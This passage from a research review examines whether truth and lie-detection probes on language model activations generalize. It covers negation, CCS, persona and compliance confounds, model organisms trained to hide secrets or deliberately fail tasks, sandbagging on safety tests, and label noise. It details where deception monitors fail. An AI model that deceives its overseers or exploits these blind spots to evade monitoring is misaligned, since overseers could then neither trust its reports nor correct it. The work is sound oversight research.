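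In a later experiment in the same paper, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game with a different template, and vice versa. The AUROC averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so the wording of the fiction game cannot fully explain the probes' performance. But both games tell the model to mislead someone, and a probe that detects that instruction would also transfer.

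The classes also differed in prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, the AUROC of a Qwen probe on Phi-3, a model from another family, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. If the padding had only removed a length cue, the score should have fallen to about 0.5, so it must also have reversed the probe's ranking of honest answers and lies. Nyoma could not determine whether the original score depended on length or whether Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler.

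### Held-out topics and the word "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested transfer between topics. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote true statements from tables and made false ones by copying in a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT reached only 54%, so a simple text cue is unlikely to explain the results.

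The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, scoring 56% to 64% depending on the layer. The threshold accounted for part of the drop. The probe classified about 70% of these sentences as true, and a threshold fitted to some of them raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the fixed pattern of the training sentences, which made each one clearly true or false, may also have contributed. They did not vary the pattern to test this.

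The training data also contained very few sentences with a negation, which turned out to matter more. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on LLaMA-30B and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on data that also included the original version of each test statement and negated statements about the other subject. The table shows the probes' accuracies at three layers, counted from the end of the network.

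| Test statements | Last | Fourth-last | Eighth-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, new probes | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, new probes | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

If the probe had detected truth at the eighth-last layer, it would have been about 81% accurate on the negated facts, as it was on the original facts. If it had ignored the word "not", it would have given each negated sentence the same answer as the original and been right about 19% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 37%, between the two, so it seems to have mixed truth with something that reverses under negation.

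Marks and Tegmark suggest that probes may be detecting how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a close association goes with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones. To test the idea, they compared probes trained on one kind of statement with probes trained on that kind and its opposite. Adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also improved transfer to quite different datasets. Neither of these comparisons contains "not", so familiarity with that word does not fully explain the benefit.

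Marks and Tegmark also tested a more general alternative explanation, that truth probes track how probable the text is. They trained a probe on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It worked well on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95. The correlation is negative on some other datasets, such as negated statements about Spanish words (−0.89), and on some of these the probe did worse than chance. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, so they must use more than probability.

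### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the negation failure with a simple formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

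The formula shows when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. In those statements p is +1, so the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth moves the activation along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates them therefore depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers. If they are equally long, it performs at chance, and if t_P is longer, its answers are inverted. This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations. In later layers the two directions were perpendicular, and in still later ones they aligned.

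The remedy also follows. If a share q of both the true and the false training statements is affirmative, the difference of means is

w = 2·t_G + 2(2q − 1)·t_P

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q is 0.5 and the second term disappears. The extra data in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment left the training set far from balanced, which may be why it helped only in part. For the test on negated facts, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 mostly affirmative ones. That makes q about 0.97, which reduces the weight on t_P by only 7%. Their probe was a neural network, so the formula is only a rough guide to what it learned.

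Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, leaving one of six topics out of the training data each time. On the omitted topic, the general direction t_G was highly accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. This is direct evidence that polarity caused the reversal. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

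For these accuracies, they subtracted each dataset's average activation, including that of the test dataset. A monitor judging a single statement has no such average, so it also needs a threshold that transfers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Bürger and colleagues' full classifier. The classifier fits one direction to truth by least squares and another to polarity by logistic regression, projects the activation onto both, and computes the answer from the two projections.

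The title *Truth is Universal* refers to finding this structure in models from several families, but later work supports a weaker claim. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models do better, especially on negation. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar difference in LLaMA-2, where "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because a smaller model lacks a general representation of truth, rather than because of the dataset.

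Balancing polarity removes one feature that a probe might track instead of truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann list several others, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". These are harder to remove because researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and most true statements of that kind are widely believed and easy to look up. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. The experiments on negation do not separate them either, since "Paris is not in Japan" is as widely believed as "Paris is in France".

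### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels can only teach a probe what people already think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid them with a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. For each yes-or-no question, they recorded the activations on two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". They subtracted the average "yes" activation from the first and the average "no" activation from the second, to remove traces of the answer word itself. They then searched for a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true and minimizes

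[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues also trained and tested CCS on every pair of datasets. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, and they concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task.

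That transfer matrix could not have revealed the kind of reversal that negation causes in other probes. CCS finds a direction but does not determine which end means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two orientations for each test set. No accuracy in the matrix can therefore fall below 50%, and a probe that misclassified 80% of a dataset would appear to be 80% accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to plain sentences and their negations on LLaMA-30B. The probe satisfied the formula almost perfectly but was only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this, but the probe that produced these figures had a hidden layer, so it could also use differences in spread or shape, which remain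 after subtraction. A purely linear probe is much less able to use those differences, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similarly poor accuracy for the other versions they tried.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula itself does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the formula are zero, which is the best possible score. They also ran experiments, because the theorem does not show that a linear probe can compute h or that training would find it.

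In the first, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with the ordinary prompts, but its accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50% with the added words, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, behaved similarly, although the effect was clear only when Alice repeated the opinion emphatically. Because only the prompt changed, these experiments show directly that the added feature caused the failure.

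This failure differs from ordinary confounding because the added words were uncorrelated with sentiment. Such a feature would cancel out in a difference-of-means probe, but CCS uses no labels, so it can pick up a feature just because it is prominent. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues classified questions using only the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. This was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS.

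*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS relies on knowledge being the second most prominent difference between the paired texts, after the one removed by subtracting the averages. The paper proposes a normalization based on clusters of activations instead. This could remove a feature like "Banana", which splits the data into visible clusters, but CCS could still find a prominent feature that varies within each cluster instead of knowledge.

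### Eighteen datasets from three papers

The 2024 forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 probes in about 25,000 tests, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. The best was a difference-of-means probe trained to recognize the topic of short texts. On average, it achieved 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on each test dataset. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36% achieved more than 80% on this measure.

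These percentages are relative, so they look higher than ordinary accuracies. If the best direct probe for a yes-or-no dataset is 62.5% accurate, random guessing would score 80% on this relative measure. When readers raised this problem, the author replied that the direct accuracies had looked sensible, but the post does not list them.

The fitting method made little difference, except that the covariance correction from the worked example made transfer worse here. The correction helped on the training dataset itself, which is the only use Marks and Tegmark recommend for it.

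In the matrix, the datasets clustered by the three papers they came from, and probes transferred better to datasets from the same paper. The prompts in one paper gave the model two answers to choose between, those in another were plain statements, and those in the third ended with a phrase about how plausible the answer was. The post suggests that some probes had adapted to the token at which the answer becomes clear, and that the extra phrase moved the relevant information elsewhere. This was a guess, because the papers also differed in subject matter and difficulty, and the comparison did not vary the ending on its own.

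### Statements inside a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) later varied the ending in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They placed 5,202 true and false statements in short chats with an assistant. In three formats, the chat ended with the assistant's true or false claim. In the longer versions, small talk followed the claim. They used linear probes on the last token in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and always tested them on topics absent from the probes' training data.

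Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short chats but poorly to the longer ones. Probes trained on short chats also transferred poorly to the longer ones, as did the classifier from Bürger and colleagues. The direction that separated true from false at the end of a short chat did not separate them after the small talk in the longer chats. A shift in the average activation cannot explain this, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centered the activations separately for each format and topic.

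They suspected that the small talk weakened the last token's link to the claim, so they ended every chat, short or long, with the same sentence asking the model to look for truths and lies. Transfer to the longer chats improved greatly, though accuracy between the short formats fell slightly. A control ending that asked the model to count letters helped less than the sentence about truths and lies, but more than no added ending. So part of the failure came from the probe reading a different kind of last token, and part from the model no longer processing the claim as something to judge. They did not measure attention, so its role remains a hypothesis.

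The content of a conversation can matter as well as its length. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that truth representations depend on context, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that these representations can drift very far over a conversation. A direction fitted to isolated statements may therefore be wrong by the twentieth message, even if the facts have not changed.

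Such a drift may occur because the model represents truth differently as the conversation goes on, or because the probe relies on something that usually accompanies truth, such as likelihood, and the two stop occurring together during the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues test for the second possibility by showing the model a series of questions with wrong answers, together with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. Another wrong answer then becomes more likely than the right one, so a probe that follows likelihood should rank it higher.

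## Testing lie and deception probes where the shortcut fails

Researchers can train truth probes on statements they write themselves, but a lie probe needs examples in which a model generates a statement it represents as false. Models seldom do this unless something in the context leads them to, so researchers add an instruction, a role or an incentive. The probe can then detect that addition instead of the lie, as with the "be deceptive" prompt described earlier. To find out which it has learned, researchers need data in which one occurs without the other.

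### Good transfer and a doubtful error rate

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets. One follows earlier work by Zou and colleagues. According to von Klinski and colleagues, it presents the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The "deceptive" half therefore contains no false statements, and the label depends only on the instruction. The other dataset contains short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

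The probes nevertheless did well in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading agent that acts on a forbidden tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety tests. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The trading scenario looks little like a list of scientific facts, so this is better evidence than a score on held-out examples from the same dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the probes too weak for a robust defense.

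The 1% figure comes from chats unrelated to deception, which is the easy case. Joshi and colleagues ran the same probes on honest text with deceptive features, including sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, and actors or translators repeating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these too. Many of the replies are false, so a falsehood detector should flag them. They count as errors only if the probe is supposed to detect an intention to deceive.

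The catch rate also depends on how the threshold is computed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the method and found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled over all the chats, whereas the method as described uses each chat's average score. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-play data from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold.

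Writing style can be a shortcut as well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports probes on Gemma 3 models with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data that collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. The information was therefore available in the activations, and the narrow training data had not forced the probes to use it. (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries to avoid such shortcuts by choosing among principal components instead.)

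### "I do not know" as a lie

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. All are on-policy, meaning the probed model wrote them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions have near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

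In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about making weapons, and says it does not, although its responses to other prompts show that it does. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

Wording may explain most of that inversion. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a score based only on whether the reply denies knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that treated every denial as honest would therefore score 0.084, close to the observed 0.12. The result also depends on the layer. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but still flagged none of them at the strict threshold.

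To rule out differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested persona directions, each computed by subtracting the average activation of honest role-play characters from that of deceptive ones. One of these, built from characters who deny what they know, had flagged nearly every denial in the full dataset, whether true or false. At Llama's middle layer, no persona direction separated the lies from the honest replies in this identically worded set better than random directions can.

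They had more success with a direction based on what the model knows. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and the researchers followed every question with the same scripted denials. The difference between the average activations for the two groups separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. However, the questions themselves still differed, and a text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. A second set with matched pairs of questions lowered this to 86%, and a direction built from that set met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

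### Lies that come from training

In the most worrying cases, the conversation contains no instruction to lie, because the model acquired its secret in training. Researchers study these cases with model organisms, which are models they train to misbehave in a known way. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the sentence or may just have learned to produce it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

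They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some falsely deny knowing the user's gender, some invent citations in answers about AI safety, and some make deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English. Each mentions the secret in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and denies it in the answer. Cooney and colleagues removed any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief that the answer denied.

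They also checked that the belief affected unrelated tasks. One model that took the user to be a woman chose feminine word endings when translating the user's sentence into French. On tasks where gender was relevant but not the topic, the older Qwen version of these models behaved as trained 60% of the time and the newer version 78%. These rates are reasonable evidence of a belief, since we shouldn't expect 100% when many of the tasks have a good answer that doesn't depend on gender.

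The table gives median detection results for these trained lies and for lies that the same base models told under a system prompt instructing them to lie. The second detector is a probe on the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and the third uses the probabilities of yes and no answers to unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
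|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the instruction probe still ranks many trained lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is near chance because its threshold was set on ordinary chats and is wrong for the new setting. The drop therefore reflects both a weaker signal and poor calibration, and a few labeled examples from the new setting could fix the calibration.

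Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender secret to an ordinary Qwen model in a system prompt, with no fine-tuning. The instruction probe did no better than on the fine-tuned model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which makes training a likely cause of its decline on the fine-tuned one.

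A language model that read the chain of thought did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because they selected models whose reasoning reveals the secret.

More powerful probes can detect lies of this kind. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts, balanced between lies and honest answers and controlled for length. Their most flexible probe is not linear. It is a small neural network that reads several layers and tokens. They tested it on two model organisms that both deny having a particular goal, which only one of them has. With the reasoning removed, the probe's AUROC was 0.995.

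The wording of the denial cannot explain that score. A general difference between the two models might explain it, but the probes also distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The activations evidently contain more information about these lies than Cooney and colleagues' probes extracted. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the training data and the type of probe, so their result does not show which change mattered more.

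### Both answers after the same persona prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues test the prompt shortcut most directly, by comparing the default assistant with characters who deny the facts. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions both as the assistant and in character, giving 8,916 answers. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, an astrologer, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The system prompt says who the character is but not what to answer, and a human reviewer checked that the two answers in each pair disagree.

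In the ordinary version of the test, each answer keeps the prompt that produced it, either "You are a helpful assistant" or a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", so the prompt reveals the label. The shared-persona version puts both answers after the persona prompt. After the conspiracy theorist's prompt, for example, the answer in one copy of the conversation is that the Moon landing was real, and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

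This also makes the true answer less likely than the false one and less in line with the instructions, which can push a score below 0.5. In the ordinary data, by contrast, Llama assigned a higher probability to the words of the true answer than to those of the false one in 83.1% of pairs.

Inserting text that the model did not write in that context could conceivably confuse a probe too. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by inserting both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt, where one answer in each pair is still out of place. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 under the shared persona, and the instruction probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.819, compared with 0.438. So unfamiliar text cannot explain the failures, which probably result from the direction in which the other properties point.

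### Reversing one companion at a time

The shared-persona test changes several things at once. To separate them, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller datasets, each of which breaks the usual link between truth and one other property.

For **likelihood**, they use the quiz already mentioned, in which wrong answers earn points. By the time the model reaches a new question, such as whether 11 is a prime number, the false answer is almost certain. Its average log likelihood is −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the true answer, and it is more likely in every pair. However, the prompt also states the correct answer to each question, which weakens the test because a probe could pass by checking whether the answer agrees with the prompt.

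For **persona belief**, the system prompt describes a character such as Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. A reply of 42 is then true but contradicts her belief, without disobeying any instruction.

For **compliance**, the model must give its answer in a particular format, and being right conflicts with following that instruction. If the question is 7 + 6 and the instruction requires square brackets, the correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket alone does not reveal the label.

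The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the probes named after their training data. The first two are from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the third is from Cooney and colleagues. The fourth is from Cundy and Gleave, who trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one repeating the information in the prompt and the other contradicting it. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last two. The fifth is a chat version of the truth probes of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger, and the sixth is a new probe.

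| Training data | Ordinary test | Shared persona | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Repeating or contradicting the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
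| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ordinary test, the five earlier probes in the table score within 0.08 of one another, too close to predict which would fail under the shared persona. There, their scores range from 0.328 to 0.901. The score of Cundy and Gleave's probe hardly changes, as one would expect if training on answers to the same prompt had made it insensitive to the prompt.

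The same probe has the worst compliance score in the table. This may be because honest answers in its training data always agree with the system prompt. But a true answer also goes against the system prompt under the shared persona, and the probe still scores 0.901 there, so it apparently responds differently to breaking a formatting rule than to stepping out of character.

Scores on the compliance test predict scores on the persona test poorly. All five earlier probes in the table score below chance on the compliance test, yet three of them score above 0.8 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues are right that these probes respond to something connected with obedience, but that doesn't explain why only some of them fail the persona test.

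The gap is clearer on Gemma 4 31B, where the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.99 on all three reversed datasets and 1.000 on the ordinary persona test, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Some other confounder must be involved, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. It could be the follow-up question itself. A model playing a flat-earther may answer "Did you lie?" in character, and the character would regard "The Earth is round" as a lie. The Nora test might miss this because it only mentions a belief and leaves the reply open, while the persona prompt makes the model speak as someone else. Nobody has tested this explanation.

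### A probe trained on disobedient truths

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, so its advantage has to come from its training examples and from where it reads the activations. A third of the examples are true and false statements, and another third are negated statements, both presented as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. In the remaining third, the system prompt calls for a wrong answer. For example, it says to always answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the wrong but obedient reply, so the true reply in these examples is both unlikely and disobedient.

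The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weak evidence, because the researchers trained the probe on data that reverse those properties. The score on persona belief is slightly more informative, since the training data contain no characters with their own beliefs. The shared-persona score of 0.976 is stronger still, because it comes from free-form sentences about new subjects, under prompts that never ask for a wrong answer.

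Even so, the true answer is the disobedient one both in the forced examples and under the shared persona, so a probe that only detected disobedience would also do well on that test. The control with the helpful-assistant prompt rules out this explanation, because the true answer is the expected one there and the probe still scores 0.978.

Most of the improvement on Llama came from reading the activation at the token that ends the turn. A probe trained on bare statements scored 0.607 under the shared persona when read at the last word and 0.898 when read at the end-of-turn token. Adding the chat format changed the score to 0.885, and adding the forced wrong answers then raised it by about 0.09. The forced answers seem to have mattered much more on Gemma 4, where the chat probe without them scored 0.215 under the shared persona and the full probe scored 0.988.

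The new probe did worse than Cundy and Gleave's on Gemma 3 27B under the shared persona, scoring 0.900 against 0.934. Its worst results were for fictional characters, with a low of 0.693 for the *Harry Potter* wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that books and websites describe fictional worlds so fully that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. The tests also used only single-exchange conversations, whereas models tend to drift into harmful personas over many messages.

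### Detectors that are not probes

Linear probes might fail only because they are simple, or because their training data contain lies the model would never tell. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples of models' own answers in 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, feigned incompetence, flattery and false explanations of an answer. They then fine-tuned the weights of Gemma 3 models to classify whether a transcript contained a lie.

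The detectors trained on half the types of lie improved from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but leveled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither more training nor combining datasets closed the gap.

When detectors did transfer, they transferred between similar forms of lying. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII art also caught models that deliberately failed chess puzzles. In both cases the model pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not improve detection in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that their detectors learned the surface features of each setting, which fits the transfer results. On-policy data and a more flexible detector are therefore not enough by themselves to prevent this.

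The labels were also unreliable. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.75 may therefore come from settings in which the supposed lies were not lies.

### When the labels are wrong

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem is general. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labeling an answer as strategically deceptive requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and often neither can be determined from its words alone.

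Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a response to a name, without aiming to influence what Alice believes. One way to test for this is to change the situation and see whether the behavior adapts, as a poker player stops bluffing against an opponent who always calls.

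Role-play makes it even harder to label a response as a lie. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model may not have been lying, just as an author isn't lying to the reader when a character lies.

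A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. But telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked in the MASK scenarios. They therefore infer that Gemini believed it was Qwen. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, but a researcher who compared it with the model's usual answer would label it a lie.

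The consequences for a probe's score depend on the kind of error. Suppose that a share α of the labeled lies are really honest, that a share β of the labeled honest answers are really lies, and that the errors are random. A perfect detector gets a pair right if both labels are correct, does no better than guessing if one is wrong, and gets the pair backwards if both are wrong. Its AUROC is therefore

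(1 − α)(1 − β) + ½[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)] = 1 − (α + β)/2

Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels of one Liars' Bench dataset, in which models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model's judgments differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.765. The checking model can be wrong, so the highest achievable score could be higher, but a probe that scores 0.75 on such data may be much more accurate than its score suggests.

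But random labeling errors can't explain a strongly inverted score. For a perfect detector to score 0.328, α and β would have to add to about 1.34, so on average two thirds of the labels would be wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can also raise a probe's score. If the "lies" are sincere answers given after a prompt that changed the model's beliefs, the labels only mark which answers followed that prompt. A probe that detects the prompt then scores close to 1, while a real deception detector cannot separate the two classes because neither contains deception. Selecting the probe with the higher score would discard the real deception detector.

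This objection applies only partly to the persona results. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A flat-earther character may be sincere in some sense, so one can dispute the word "lie". The factually correct answer is still clear, though, and a probe that scores 0.328 is not tracking correctness. On Llama, the Nora test is evidence that the "Did you lie?" probe is not tracking the character's beliefs either, since its scores followed the arithmetic rather than the stated belief (0.993).

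Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labeling problem and find each useful but incomplete. One is to detect statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive, but that still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the chain of thought, as Cooney and colleagues do. A detector might then learn to recognize only deception that the model spells out, and deception missing from the chain of thought would be labeled honest. Researchers could also train a belief into a model, but they would still need to know whether the model really holds it. Observing models that act on their own, such as by running code, gives stronger evidence of belief because actions can contradict words. But behavior in natural settings has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all.

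### True statements that mislead

Detecting falsehoods also misses deception that uses only true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Samuel Bronston, a witness in an American court case who had held personal accounts in Swiss banks. When asked whether he had ever had one, he replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. The reply was true but falsely suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

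Berger trained truth probes on three small models using Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Some probes were trained on the bare statements, and others on each statement as the answer to a question. The test set had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a true but misleading answer. One question was which industry Broadcom operates in, and the misleading answer was that it originally made LEDs. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes classified as false.

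| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statement | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | question and answer | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | statement | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | question and answer | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | statement | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | question and answer | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

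Probes trained on bare statements missed around half of the misleading truths. The question-and-answer format raised the share caught by 16 to 26 percentage points and lowered the share of honest answers flagged, so the improvement was not just a greater tendency to flag any answer.

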